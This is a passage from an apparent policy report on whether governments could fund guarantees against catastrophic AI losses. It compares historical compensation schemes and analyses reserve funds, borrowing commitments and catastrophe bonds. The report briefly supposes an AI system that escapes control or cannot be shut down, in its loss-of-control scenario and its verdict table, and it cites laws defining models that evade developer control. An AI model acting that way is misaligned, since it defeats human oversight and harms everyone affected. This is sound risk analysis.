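When Britain went to war in 1939, its government had promised to compensate owners of bombed buildings only after the war, on a scale it would choose once it knew the total damage. The War Damage Act of March 1941 replaced this promise with a definite scheme. Property owners had to pay annual contributions for five years, which the government expected to raise about £200 million. Households could buy separate cover for their belongings. The state met the remaining cost and eventually paid out more than £1 billion, about a tenth of Britain's annual output at the end of the war.

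Owners whose buildings could be repaired did best, because the state paid the reasonable cost of repairs even if prices had risen. If a building was beyond repair, the state paid what it had been worth in March 1939. It began making most of these payments in 1947, with interest and a 45 percent supplement. Building costs had roughly doubled since 1939, so an owner who had waited six years for the money would usually have needed more to rebuild.

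Even these owners fared much better than Japanese claimants. Britain escaped invasion and kept its government. The United States also sent it food, weapons and raw materials on very generous terms under the Lend-Lease Act, which took effect in the same month as the War Damage Act.

In New Zealand, a public insurer, the Earthquake Commission (EQC), covered each insured home for up to NZ$100,000 plus tax, along with some land and contents. Private insurers covered damage above that limit, and the state had to make up any shortfall in EQC's fund. A series of earthquakes struck Christchurch and the surrounding region from September 2010, including one in February 2011 that killed 185 people. The damage came to about NZ$40 billion, or 20 percent of the country's annual output.

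EQC received more than 460,000 claims and paid out more than NZ$10 billion, about 5 percent of New Zealand's annual output. Its fund of about NZ$6 billion and more than NZ$4 billion from foreign reinsurers covered most of the cost, so the earthquakes tested EQC's preparations more than the state's guarantee. In 2012 the government tripled the levy on policyholders to help rebuild the fund.

The legal limit on EQC's cover only partly limited what the state paid. AMI, a private insurer of about a third of the homes in Christchurch, was not certain it could pay its claims, so the government took them over at a cost of more than NZ$1 billion. This case fits well with Trout's argument that governments will rescue disaster victims even without a formal promise.

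EQC had more trouble processing claims than financing them. Assessors had to decide which earthquake had caused which damage, and some repairs failed and had to be done again. A few homeowners were still in dispute almost ten years after the earthquakes. In 2020, a public inquiry criticised EQC's preparation and its treatment of claimants.

Japan's 1961 law on nuclear accidents made a plant's operator liable without limit, but required it to arrange only a small part of the money in advance. By 2011 that part was ¥120 billion for a large plant. The state was to help with larger losses, though the law set no amount. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and its operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), soon faced claims for trillions of yen.

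Parliament created a public body that August to give TEPCO the money to keep paying. The state supported the body with bonds of up to ¥5 trillion and has since raised the limit to ¥15.4 trillion, about 3 percent of Japan's output in 2011. TEPCO had begun provisional payments of up to ¥1 million per household within two months of the accident. It has since paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, including the cost of removing radioactive material.

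TEPCO and the other nuclear operators are repaying the public money through annual contributions that will continue for decades, while taxpayers pay the interest. In effect, the other operators owe a retrospective premium that parliament introduced after the accident. They had to pay it even though every reactor in the country had shut down by May 2012 and several were making large losses. They could recover part of the cost from their electricity customers.

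### What separated success from failure

The table compares the cost of each guarantee with the annual output of the economy backing it. Output is a more useful measure than a fund's reserves because a government can tax output or borrow against it after the reserves run out.

| Case | Promise | Cost relative to annual output | Guarantor afterwards | What claimants received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
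| Japan, 1946 | War damage and losses on state orders | About 100% | Defeated and occupied | On average 63% for individuals and 7% for companies, before severe inflation |
| Chernobyl, from 1991 | Pensions, care and housing | Unclear, but 22% of Belarus's 1991 budget | Dissolved; three states took over its duties | Benefits reduced by inflation and often late |
| Iceland, 2008 | €20,000 per saver | About 40% | Fund failed; state survived with outside loans | Compensation for foreign savers from other countries, starting within months |
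| Ohio, 1985 | Savings at about 70 institutions | About 0.1% | Fund failed; state intervened | Their principal, mostly within months |
| Rhode Island, 1991 | Savings at 45 institutions | About 8%, before recoveries | Fund failed; state borrowed | Their principal, in some cases after two years |
| Britain, from 1941 | Repairs, or the 1939 value of a building | About 10% | Undefeated, with large debts | Full repair costs, but less than the cost of rebuilding |
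| New Zealand, from 2010 | NZ$100,000 per home, plus some land and contents | About 5% | Fund exhausted; state solvent | Most of the money within a few years, some after almost a decade |
| Fukushima, from 2011 | Unlimited compensation from the operator, with state help | About 3% | Operator under state control; state solvent | First payments within two months |

The three guarantees that held cost between 3 and 10 percent of annual output. Iceland's cost about 40 percent and Japan's wartime promises about 100 percent. Grenada and Haiti, where disasters cost roughly two years' and one year's output, also lost much of their capacity to pay. A class C loss would be a third of annual US output. None of these cases falls between 10 and 40 percent, so they give no direct evidence about whether a state could cover a loss of that size.

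Ohio and Rhode Island do not fit the pattern because their funds had so little capital relative to the deposits they covered. One bank's loss exhausted Ohio's reserves. Iceland's fund faced claims from most of its banking system at once, whereas New Zealand's public insurer collected levies nationwide and most of the damage was in one region. AMI failed in the same disaster partly because its customers were concentrated there. An AI guarantee would resemble Iceland's more than New Zealand's, since so many businesses depend on the same few models.

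Outside money also made a large difference. Foreign reinsurers paid for much of Christchurch's reconstruction, the United States supplied wartime Britain, and British and Dutch schemes paid Landsbanki's customers when Iceland's fund could not. But outside help does not always reach claimants. The occupation authority that arranged large amounts of American aid for Japan after 1945 also insisted on cancelling the indemnities.

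A change of government or regime could matter even more than money. Japan's finance ministry intended to pay until another authority overruled it. After the Soviet Union dissolved, its promise passed to states with smaller populations, collapsing currencies and different priorities. In Britain and New Zealand, the governments that had made the promises, or their elected successors, stayed in power long enough to keep them.

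Being able to delay or spread out payments helped every state that remained in control. Fukushima's costs are affordable partly because the nuclear operators can repay them over decades. Britain postponed payments for destroyed buildings until the war was over, and Rhode Island spread the cost of a sudden demand for cash over years of sales tax payments. Iceland's fund had three months to pay, later extended to about a year, but Landsbanki's estate took more than seven years to repay depositors. There was enough money to cover the guaranteed deposits, but it arrived far too late for savers with bills to pay.

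These advantages tend to occur together, so eight cases are too few to separate their effects. A stable state can borrow more easily, for example, and a state is more likely to remain stable if its losses are smaller. Because Britain had nearly every advantage and defeated Japan had almost none, comparing them doesn't show whether Britain would still have paid if its losses had been three times as large.

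### Where the historical cases mislead

The cases are famous because something dramatic happened, so their failure rate is a poor guide to the chance that an ordinary guarantee will fail. Governments pay many smaller insurance claims that historians don't write about. The selection can also make guarantees look safer than they are, because governments have often refused to insure the worst risks. For instance, American planners declined to guarantee individuals against losses from nuclear war, so there is no such guarantee to include in the comparison.

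Wealthy countries that keep good records are also overrepresented, particularly among the successes. New Zealand and Japan entered their disasters with functioning courts and access to credit. Haiti had far fewer of these advantages, and it had no comparable national guarantee to count as a success or failure. When a state collapses completely, researchers may not even be able to establish how much it owed.

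All three successful guarantees covered damage that stayed largely within one country or, in Britain's case, left a powerful ally unharmed. Reinsurers in Zurich or Munich could pay for homes in Christchurch because the earthquake had not damaged their offices, customers and investments. A worldwide AI catastrophe would leave few reinsurers or allies unharmed and able to pay.

The cause of loss was also easier to identify in most of these cases. An assessor in Christchurch might argue about which earthquake had cracked a wall, but the same public insurer covered both earthquakes. After an AI failure, an assessor might have to decide whether a company lost money because the model was defective, because the company used it carelessly, or because of the wider recession that followed. Each answer could make a different insurer or government responsible.

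War may be the closest comparison for an ongoing AI catastrophe, such as repeated attacks or a system that people cannot shut down. Britain could postpone large payments because it expected to assess its losses when the war ended. If an AI catastrophe had no clear end, a state would have to either pay early claimants before it knew its total losses or make everyone wait indefinitely.

Other AI disasters might be easier to pay for than these wars. If a software failure stopped factories for three months without damaging them, production could recover as soon as engineers fixed the software. Japan in 1945, by contrast, had to replace bombed factories and sunken ships before it could produce enough for its people.

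## Which sizes and kinds of AI harm a state can cover

A state covers a loss if it pays every valid claim in full, in money that keeps its real value, and soon enough to help. "In full" means the amount the law promised, which may be much less than the harm people suffered. A state could meet all three conditions by promising very little, so any estimate of what it can cover depends on how much it has promised.

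One formula combines the first two tests:

real cover = share of the claim paid × (prices at the time of the loss ÷ prices at the time of payment)

If a state pays 90 percent of a claim after prices have risen by half, the payment is worth 60 percent of the claim in real terms (0.9 ÷ 1.5). Japanese individuals kept 63 percent of their war claims on average, but inflation had reduced the real value of that share to about 2.5 percent of the original claims by the end of 1947.

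How quickly people need to be paid depends on the claimant, but the fund for victims of the September 2001 attacks offers a benchmark. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran it, writes in his *Final Report* that it completed its work within 33 months and that 97 percent of eligible bereaved families took part. It paid about $7 billion for 2,880 deaths and 2,680 injuries, according to Greenspan and Zins's *Final Report of the Special Master* (2004). The fund resolved 7,408 claims. At that pace, a million claims would take about 370 years, so a government would need roughly 135 such organisations working at once to finish in 33 months.

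Insurers already recognise some of these requirements. In *Addressing Growing Protection Gaps through Better Public-Private Insurance Programmes*, Schernberg (2026) compares 14 public insurance schemes for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance chief executives. She says such schemes should limit the burden on public finances, leave room for private insurers, stay affordable and pay claims quickly. None of these conditions concerns what the money will buy.

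### What the loss classes mean in lives

Governments often put a price on preventing deaths when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. This price, called the value of a statistical life, reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses this figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026). Dividing each loss class by $14.2 million gives an equivalent number of deaths.

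| Class | Loss | Deaths of equal value | A figure of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | 7,000 | The limit of the US terrorism insurance programme |
| B | $1 trillion | 70,000 | Lost output in the worse version of the Lloyd's blackout scenario |
| C | $10 trillion | 704,000 | US health losses from COVID-19 |
| D | $100 trillion | 7 million | More than three years of US output |

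Governments pay bereaved families less than $14.2 million per death. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund awarded an average of $2,082,128 per death, and a median of $1,677,633, after deducting money that families received from other sources, such as life insurance (*Compensation for Deceased Victims*, 2005). After the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government offered families up to $9,000 towards each funeral. What a million deaths would cost the state depends on which of these amounts it pays.

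| Payment for each death | Cost of a million deaths |
|---|---|
| $9,000, the limit on COVID-19 funeral assistance | $9 billion |
| $2.1 million, the average September 11 award | $2.1 trillion |
| $3.7 million, roughly the same award in 2026 prices | $3.7 trillion |
| $14.2 million, the value of a statistical life | $14.2 trillion |

The same million deaths could therefore cost the state less than a class A loss or more than a class C loss. Nobody received compensation specifically for the US health losses that Trout and colleagues attribute to COVID-19. The trillions that Congress approved went mainly to workers, businesses, hospitals and state governments. The United States remained solvent through a class C loss, but most of that loss never became a claim, so the pandemic does not show that the country could have paid for a loss of that size.

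The value of a statistical life also doesn't measure the resources a state has lost. Seven million deaths would be a class D loss, but about 98 percent of Americans would survive, along with the country's factories and power stations. At the average September 11 award, the state would owe about $15 trillion for those deaths, or half a year's output. It would struggle to pay, but it would still have a working economy to tax. A disaster that instead destroyed $100 trillion of property would wipe out roughly everything Americans have built.

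### Where legal definitions and known disasters fall

AI safety laws set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than class A. California's law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold for deaths at 100, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed an amended version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's thresholds.

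With each death valued at $14.2 million, the 50-death threshold amounts to $710 million, which is close to the property threshold. A class A loss is 100 times the property threshold. In many countries, private insurers or a solvent government could cover a $1 billion loss.

Both laws require developers to assess and report risks, but neither promises to compensate anyone. Under the definition, an incident counts only if a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A backstop that used this definition would exclude a large part of what businesses fear. For example, if a popular model made subtle errors in thousands of companies' accounts, those errors would probably not count.

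The definition also leaves room for disputes about which financial losses count and what caused the harm. New York does not count a fall in share values as property damage, and courts might not count lost business income either. Both states exclude harm from information that people could have found in much the same form elsewhere. After an engineered pandemic, a developer could therefore argue that its model had only repeated published research. Bereaved families might have to wait for a court to decide how much the model had contributed.

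Estimates for nuclear accidents come closer to the sums in question. In 2012, France's nuclear safety institute, the IRSN, estimated that a major accident at one French reactor would cost about €430 billion, or more than 20 percent of the country's annual output. It estimated that an accident with a controlled release of radioactive material would cost about €120 billion. More than a third of the larger figure came from damage to France's image, which would reduce tourism and exports. A hotel far from the reactor might lose most of its guests without a legal claim.

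In dollars, the major accident falls between classes A and B. Relative to the economy, an equivalent loss for the United States would be about $6 trillion, which is closer to class C. The accident's loss is between 10 and 40 percent of output, a range that includes none of the historical cases, but this figure is an estimate, and no state has had to pay it.

Existing guarantees are either much smaller or formally unlimited. Among the schemes that Schernberg compares, the largest fixed limit is the US terrorism programme's $100 billion, which includes the insurers' share. Germany limits its terrorism guarantee to about €6 billion. Britain, France, Spain and New Zealand have given some unlimited guarantees, but none of those schemes has faced claims as large as a class A loss. States therefore have little practical experience of backing catastrophe insurance above $100 billion.

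### Four possible guarantors

A loss that is routine for one government can ruin another. The rounded figures below are for about 2025. Revenue means federal revenue for the United States, the main state budget for California, and all public revenue for the United Kingdom and Iceland.

| Guarantor | Annual revenue | Annual output | Class A, share of output | Class B, share of output | Class C, share of output |
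|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $5.2 trillion | $30 trillion | 0.3% | 3% | 33% |
| United Kingdom | $1.6 trillion | $4 trillion | 2.5% | 25% | 250% |
| California | $220 billion | $4.2 trillion | 2.4% | 24% | 240% |
| Iceland | $17 billion | $40 billion | 250% | 2,500% | 25,000% |

California's economy is slightly larger than the United Kingdom's, but the state would be a much weaker guarantor. A class A loss would equal about 45 percent of California's annual revenue, compared with 6 percent of Britain's. Californians also pay federal taxes, which limits how much more the state could collect. California doesn't have its own currency, must pass a balanced budget, and generally needs voters' approval to issue bonds backed by its taxes. An election could take months, so the state might fail the test of speed even if lenders were willing. In practice, a Californian guarantee for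 a class B loss would depend on federal help.

Britain borrows in its own currency, but lenders still limit how much it can borrow. In the first year of the pandemic it borrowed about 15 percent of its output while interest rates stayed low, partly because the Bank of England was buying government bonds. In September 2022 a new government announced about £45 billion a year of tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Long-term interest rates jumped within days, and the Bank had to buy bonds again to protect pension funds. Lenders reacted worse to these permanent tax cuts than to the larger but temporary cost of the pandemic. Catastrophe claims would also be temporary, which should help, but a class B loss would be about 25 percent of Britain's output.

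Past guarantees that succeeded cost up to 10 percent of output, while Iceland's, at about 40 percent, failed. Applied to today's economies, those percentages give an uncertain range of $3 trillion to $12 trillion for the United States, $400 billion to $1.6 trillion for the United Kingdom, and $4 billion to $16 billion for Iceland. The same calculation would give California a range of $420 billion to $1.7 trillion, or about two to eight times its annual revenue. That is plainly too high, because output is a fair guide only for a government that can tax most of it and borrow against it.

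The loss would also fall in particular places. World output is about $115 trillion, so a $10 trillion loss spread evenly across it would cost each country about 9 percent of its output. If every government compensated only its own residents, the United States would owe $2.6 trillion and Iceland about $3.5 billion, both below the uncertain range. But there would be no unharmed country to help.

A government that promises to pay the damages developers owe, as in Trout's indemnity programme, could have to pay for harm abroad. Most of the leading developers are American, and foreign victims might win damages from them. If the US government made such a promise without excluding foreign claims, it could owe the full $10 trillion, a third of US output. Iceland faced a similar problem with its banks' foreign savers.

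### How the kind of harm changes the answer

**The failure of a widely used model** is the easiest kind of harm for a state to finance, because it may leave buildings, machines and workers unharmed. Processing the claims would be harder. A $1 trillion loss with claims averaging $50,000 would produce 20 million claims, more than 40 times as many as the Christchurch earthquakes did, and assessors would have to establish the cause of each loss.

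The United States has paid sums of this size quickly by requiring less proof. In 2020 and 2021 it issued more than 11 million loans, worth about $800 billion, to help businesses keep paying their staff, and later forgave most of them. Government inspectors estimated that $64 billion of this went to potentially fraudulent borrowers. A state could pay for a class B model failure in a similar way, but many payments would be larger or smaller than the recipient's loss.

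The state also has less reason to insure this kind of harm. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance can improve safety most when accidents are catastrophic and harm people other than the customer. Customers can leave a company that sells a faulty product, so the company already has a reason to be careful. The state may therefore be best able to pay for failures that customers and private insurers could manage with less public help.

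**Cyberattack on infrastructure.** Published scenarios put losses at between a few hundred billion dollars and several trillion, but most of those losses would not lead to insurance claims. In the Lloyd's blackout study, insurers paid about $21 billion in a scenario that cost the economy $243 billion. A state could afford a backstop that covered only existing insurance policies, but replacing all lost income would cost more than ten times as much.

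Schernberg thinks the theoretical case for a public scheme to cover extreme cyberattacks is good. But she warns that models of such attacks produce widely different loss estimates, and that rapidly changing threats make it hard to define when the state should start paying. An attack could also cut off the payment systems and electricity that claimants would depend on.

**Engineered pandemic.** The state's bill would depend heavily on whether it had promised to pay for deaths or for lost business. Schernberg cites an estimate that US business interruption losses reached about $1 trillion a month during the COVID-19 pandemic. If insurers had covered them, claims from small businesses alone could have used up the capital of US property and casualty insurers within a few months. The estimate looks too high as a measure of real losses, because US output in the worst quarter of 2020 was about 10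 percent below its earlier level, a shortfall of roughly $500 billion over three months.

Even so, an open-ended promise to replace business income would be dangerous for the state. Most proposals that Schernberg reviews would pay for a limited time, such as three months, and insurers would bear at most 5 percent of the cost. At the estimated $1 trillion a month, three months would cost the state nearly $3 trillion. She concludes that such a scheme could at best supply cash to smaller businesses alongside much wider public spending.

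Fixed awards for deaths would be easier to manage because officials would not have to calculate each victim's lost income. They would still need a rule for deciding which deaths to attribute to the pandemic. Establishing that an AI model had helped create the pathogen would be even harder, so the state might need to pay families before settling that question.

**Loss of control.** An AI system that escaped control and was then shut down might leave damage much like that of a cyberattack. But if people could not stop the system, the state would not know how much it would eventually owe. Suppose the state could pay $5 trillion in total and valid claims were arriving at $1 trillion a quarter. If it paid them all in full, it would run out of money after five quarters. If claims kept arriving at that rate for ten quarters, it could have paid everyone half, but it would have learned this only at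 the end. It could pay a small fixed amount early, though claimants would not know whether they would receive the rest.

No promise of payment can cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or to claim. Multiplying the US value of a statistical life by the world's population gives more than $110,000 trillion, about a thousand times annual world output. That figure may help show how much effort prevention deserves, but nobody could ever pay it. For insurance, a catastrophe that left scattered survivors and no working government would be little different from extinction.

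### Verdicts by size and kind

The verdicts below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and no published study supplies them. They apply to the US federal government and to losses mainly within the country. In the pandemic row, the loss is all deaths, valued at $14.2 million each, and the state has promised $2.1 million per death. In the other rows, it has promised to pay for the whole loss.

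| Kind of harm | A: $100 billion | B: $1 trillion | C: $10 trillion | D: $100 trillion or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of a widely used model | **Yes.** The debt is small and public offices still work | **Probably.** The money is available, but disputes may delay it | **Depends.** Output may recover, but the state must borrow a third of a year's output | **No.** The loss exceeds three years of output |
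| Cyberattack on infrastructure | **Probably.** The state can pay if its records and payment systems survive | **Depends.** A long blackout could delay payment and raise prices | **Unlikely.** Damage on this scale would limit both production and payment | **No.** Money could not replace the missing goods |
| Engineered pandemic | **Yes.** Awards come to $15 billion | **Yes.** Awards come to $150 billion | **Probably.** Awards come to $1.5 trillion, on top of emergency relief | **Unlikely.** Awards come to $15 trillion while many people are ill or afraid to work |
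| Loss of control | **Probably.** The state can pay once the damage has stopped | **Depends.** Officials may not know the total or whether the damage is over | **Unlikely.** The state may have lost control of its own systems | **No.** Neither the money nor the institutions would be adequate |
| Extinction | **Does not arise.** The harm is larger than this class | **Does not arise.** The harm is larger than this class | **Does not arise.** The harm is larger than this class | **No.** Nobody remains to pay or to claim |

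The pandemic verdicts look surprisingly favourable because the state has promised to pay only about 15 percent of the value placed on each death. Schernberg considers pandemics harder to insure than cyberattacks, the opposite of the ranking here, because she assesses cover for lost business income. If the state also promised to cover that income, a class C pandemic would move from "probably" to "depends" or worse.

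The United Kingdom's economy is less than a seventh the size of the American one, so most verdicts would apply to losses about one class smaller. Whether Britain could cover a class B loss would be as uncertain as whether the United States could cover a class C loss. Iceland could not cover even a class A loss within its borders, which would be about two and a half times its annual output, though with fewer than half a million people it has little to destroy.

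### Which assumptions move the boundaries

Between classes A and B, the main uncertainty for the United States is whether officials could process the claims. Fixed payments based on tax records could allow the government to cover most class B losses. If the law required proof of every loss, or an attack disabled the payment systems, some claimants could wait years even after a class A failure.

For class C, the crucial assumptions are about lenders and where the losses fall. The United States could probably afford the interest, but only if lenders kept buying its bonds. If many countries shared the loss, each would have to borrow less, but the US share would rise again if its guarantee included foreign victims of American developers. Existing debt also matters, because a government that already owed twice its annual output would have much less room to borrow than one that owed half its annual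 output.

Faster growth could raise the limit. If AI doubled US output before a catastrophe, 10 to 40 percent of it would be $6 trillion to $24 trillion, and a class C loss would move towards the safer end of the range. This holds only if the new output survives the catastrophe.

The state could afford a class D loss only if it promised to pay for a small part of it. The lowest awards from the September 11 fund were $250,000. At that rate, seven million deaths would cost about $1.8 trillion, roughly 6 percent of US output, which the state might well be able to pay. Families would receive less than 2 percent of the official value of a life, but they could rely on receiving it. A similar reduction would not help much if the $100 trillion loss consisted of destroyed homes, factories and power stations, because money alone could not replace them.

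## Ways to keep the money for claims safe from the catastrophe

Before a catastrophe, a state can save money for claims, pay someone else to bear part of the loss, store goods that people will need, or promise less. These measures make payment depend less on the state's revenue and credit after the event, but most of them make it depend on something else that the same catastrophe might also damage.

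### What a prepaid fund should hold

EQC, New Zealand's public earthquake insurer, had saved about NZ$6 billion before the Christchurch earthquakes, but much of that was money the government owed to itself. *Why does the Earthquake Commission have a fund?* (Littlewood, 2011) reports that New Zealand government securities made up 69 percent of the fund in June 2010, and foreign shares made up most of the rest. Combining EQC's accounts with the government's cancels this debt and leaves only about NZ$1.8 billion of the fund.

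A fund that holds its own government's bonds must sell them, or have the government repay them, before it can pay claims. Either way, someone has to lend to the state after the disaster. New Zealand's debt office had agreed to buy back EQC's bonds at their pre-disaster price, which would have protected EQC from a fall in bond prices by passing the loss to the government. Such a fund strengthens the state only if the government borrows less from other lenders while the fund is growing, and so has more room to borrow later.

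New Zealand bought foreign shares to escape this dependence. In 2001 the finance minister, Michael Cullen, let EQC hold up to 35 percent of the fund in them because after a major earthquake they "would hold their value and could be sold quickly", according to a statement on the news site Scoop. As he expected, the Christchurch earthquakes had little effect on share prices in New York or London, and EQC sold all its foreign shares to help pay claims, as *NZ to rebuild $5b earthquake fund from ground zero* reports.

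Littlewood nevertheless argues that a government insurer doesn't need savings, because the government can tax and "will never disappear". That assumption was reasonable for an earthquake that cost New Zealand 20 percent of a year's output, but it is a poor one for a catastrophe that could shrink the tax base. States can also disappear, as the Soviet Union did.

His point about cost is stronger. The fund's passively managed foreign shares lost an average of 0.6 percent a year between mid-2002 and mid-2010, while the government's ten-year borrowing cost averaged 6.1 percent. On the NZ$1.6 billion of shares that EQC held at the end, that gap of 6.7 percentage points costs more than NZ$100 million a year. This is more than EQC's entire levy income, which was about US$67 million, or roughly NZ$90 million, according to *NZ quake fund skates on very thin reserves* (2011). Those eight years included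 two slumps in world share prices, so the usual cost would be lower.

The shares fell by 17 to 19 percent in the year to June 2009, and it was only luck that the earthquakes did not happen then. An AI catastrophe could itself cause a fall in share prices. American companies make up more than 60 percent of the value of the main world share indices, and the largest of them are AI-related. A fund for AI claims would therefore have to avoid much of the world market. Even then, no mix of countries could preserve the fund's full value if output fell in most of them at once, because every share or bond is a claim on what somebody will produce.

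Foreign governments can also block a fund's access to assets it holds abroad. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. If an American AI system caused worldwide harm, other countries might freeze an American fund's assets to compensate their own victims.

The fund also needs protection from its own government. EQC's money is legally separate from the state's, but EQC's *Managing Risk* (2019) explains that the minister can require EQC to pay a dividend of any size. *Investment Policies for Natural Disaster Fund*, a ministerial direction published in the New Zealand Gazette, required EQC to consult the minister before selling anything except bank bills after a disaster likely to cost it more than NZ$250 million. Such a rule lets the government prevent a damaging sale, but a government short of money could also use it to delay payment.

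### What a $1 trillion fund would cost

Suppose the United States wanted to save enough in ten years to pay a class B loss. If the fund earns a real return r, the contribution at the end of each year is

contribution = target × r ÷ ((1 + r)¹⁰ − 1)

To reach its target of $1 trillion at a real return of 3 percent, the fund would need contributions of $87 billion a year. That is 1.7 percent of federal revenue, or 12 percent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. If the catastrophe came after five years, the fund would hold only about $463 billion.

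The target must be higher if the assets would lose value in the catastrophe. Norway's oil fund, which holds all its investments abroad, lost about 41 percent on its shares in 2008. To have $1 trillion left after a 40 percent fall, a fund needs $1.67 trillion beforehand ($1 trillion ÷ 0.6), which raises the contribution to $145 billion a year.

| Loss to cover | Annual contribution if assets keep their value | Share of current federal revenue | Annual contribution if assets fall 40% |
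|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, $100 billion | $8.7 billion | 0.2% | $14.5 billion |
| Class B, $1 trillion | $87 billion | 1.7% | $145 billion |
| Class C, $10 trillion | $872 billion | 17% | $1.45 trillion |
| Class D, $100 trillion | $8.7 trillion | 168% | $14.5 trillion |

The United States could afford a class B fund, although it could probably borrow enough to cover most class B losses. The fund would be useful mainly because it could pay claims while the bond market was closed. The government's ability to borrow for a class C loss is much less certain, but a fund to cover one would have to be about five times the size of Norway's, the world's largest at around $2 trillion. A $1 trillion fund would pay a tenth of class C claims. A smaller country would gain more from saving. Britain's ability to borrow for a class B loss is doubtful, but saving the same $87 billion a year would take 5.5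 percent of its public revenue.

The contributions also have to come from savings rather than borrowing. A government that already runs a deficit would have to borrow the $87 billion unless it raised taxes, cut spending or charged AI companies. Borrowing in calm years to buy foreign assets could still be worthwhile, because it secures the cash before lenders have a reason to refuse. But the state would enter the catastrophe with $1 trillion more debt.

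A fund that pays for one catastrophe also needs years to rebuild before it can pay for another. In 2023, more than a decade after the Christchurch earthquakes, EQC's fund still held only NZ$370 million, according to Investment News NZ.

### Florida's right to borrow

A state can also pay for a guaranteed loan instead of saving the whole sum. Florida did this in 2008 for its Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, which reinsures home insurers. According to the Florida Senate's *Status of the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund* (2008), the fund could owe about $28 billion for one hurricane season but had only $6.3 billion available. It planned to borrow the rest by selling bonds after a storm and to repay them through a levy on insurance policies.

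Florida worried that investors might not buy the bonds, so it paid Berkshire Hathaway $224 million to commit to buying $4 billion of them at 6.5 percent interest if hurricane losses exceeded about $16 billion. The state's leaders approved the deal in July 2008. Lehman Brothers failed in September, and by October the fund estimated that it could borrow only $3 billion from other investors over the next year. Berkshire's commitment now made up more than half of the fund's borrowing capacity. Even so, the worst season could have left the fund $14.5 billion short.

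Florida had replaced its dependence on the bond market with dependence on one company, Berkshire. It chose well. The D&O Diary's *A Closer Look at Buffett's Letter to Berkshire Shareholders* (2009) notes that Berkshire's book value per share fell 9.6 percent in 2008, while the S&P 500 lost 37 percent. But Berkshire also sells reinsurance, so a severe hurricane could have weakened it just when Florida needed its money.

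The state's attorney general, Bill McCollum, voted against the deal. Claims Journal's *Florida, Berkshire Hathaway Strike $224 Million Deal on Insurance Fund* (2008) reports that he saw only a 3 to 4 percent chance of needing the money and expected the federal government to offer a cheap loan. At 3 percent, Florida's expected borrowing was $120 million, so it paid $1.87 for each dollar of expected borrowing. The Senate's staff gave a 5 percent chance of a storm large enough to exhaust the fund, which would bring that figure down to $1.12. Florida would also have had to repay the loan. The price makes sense only if cash right after a hurricane is worth far more than cash at other times. No storm triggered the commitment, and Florida did not renew it, according to The Insurance Insider's *Florida fund goes cold on reinsurance; may fuel $2.5-$3bn demand hike*.

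A similar arrangement could help a state like California with a class A loss. At Florida's price of 5.6 percent, the right to borrow $100 billion would cost $5.6 billion a year, or about 2.5 percent of the state's revenue, if anyone would sell it. But the US government would struggle to find a strong enough seller. Berkshire ended 2025 with more than $300 billion in cash and similar assets, but it kept most of that in US Treasury bills. To lend to the government after a catastrophe, Berkshire would first have to sell or redeem the government's existing debt.

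### Catastrophe bonds and the failure of Lehman Brothers

Investors in a catastrophe bond hand over their money at the start, so the bond doesn't rely on a promise to lend. A separate company holds the money as collateral and pays it to the bond's sponsor, usually an insurer, if the defined disaster occurs. This removes the risk that investors will fail to pay. The Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018) goes further and describes the structure as eliminating counterparty risk, but the sponsor still depends on the assets the company buys with the investors' money.

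When Lehman went bankrupt in 2008, four bonds were left with nobody to cover the shortfall in their collateral. Investors had wanted interest linked to the rates at which banks lend to each other, so a Lehman subsidiary had agreed to pay that interest and make up any shortfall in exchange for the income from the collateral. This arrangement allowed the collateral to be riskier than investors expected, and Insurance Times reports that some of it was debt linked to subprime mortgages.

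All four bonds eventually defaulted although no insured disaster had occurred, according to *A Comprehensive Overview of the Insurance-Linked Securities Market*, a report by the NAIC, the association of American insurance regulators. The report lists other causes besides Lehman's failure. Some collateral could not be sold when markets froze, some matured later than the bonds it backed, and Lehman was not required to add more as prices fell. If a hurricane had triggered the bonds that autumn, the insurers might have received less than the coverage they had paid for.

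The four bonds were worth about $585 million, based on the amounts in Artemis' *Lehman Brothers related catastrophe bonds on credit watch*, and made up about 4 percent of the market. Yet investors bought no new catastrophe bonds from September 2008 until the following February. A banker at BNP Paribas told Evans (2009), in *Cat Bond Market Still Seeking Collateral Solution*, that issuers had accepted much weaker credit to save 5 or 10 basis points a year. On a $100 million bond, that is $50,000 to $100,000 a year.

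Issuers then turned to government-backed collateral. Evans describes new bonds backed by debt guaranteed by a US federal agency, notes from Germany's state development bank, and World Bank debt. Funds that hold US Treasury bills later became the usual choice. This works well for hurricanes, which do not threaten the credit of the United States. For an AI catastrophe, it makes the collateral depend on the government's ability to repay its debt, which is the dependence the bond was supposed to remove.

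How much that matters depends on the size of the loss. After a class A or B catastrophe, investors would probably rush to buy Treasury bills, and the collateral might gain value. After a class C catastrophe, the government would be borrowing heavily, and bond companies selling a large amount of its debt would compete with it for the same lenders. Holding debt from several unconnected governments as collateral would reduce this danger if the catastrophe did not affect all of them.

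### Catastrophe bonds for AI

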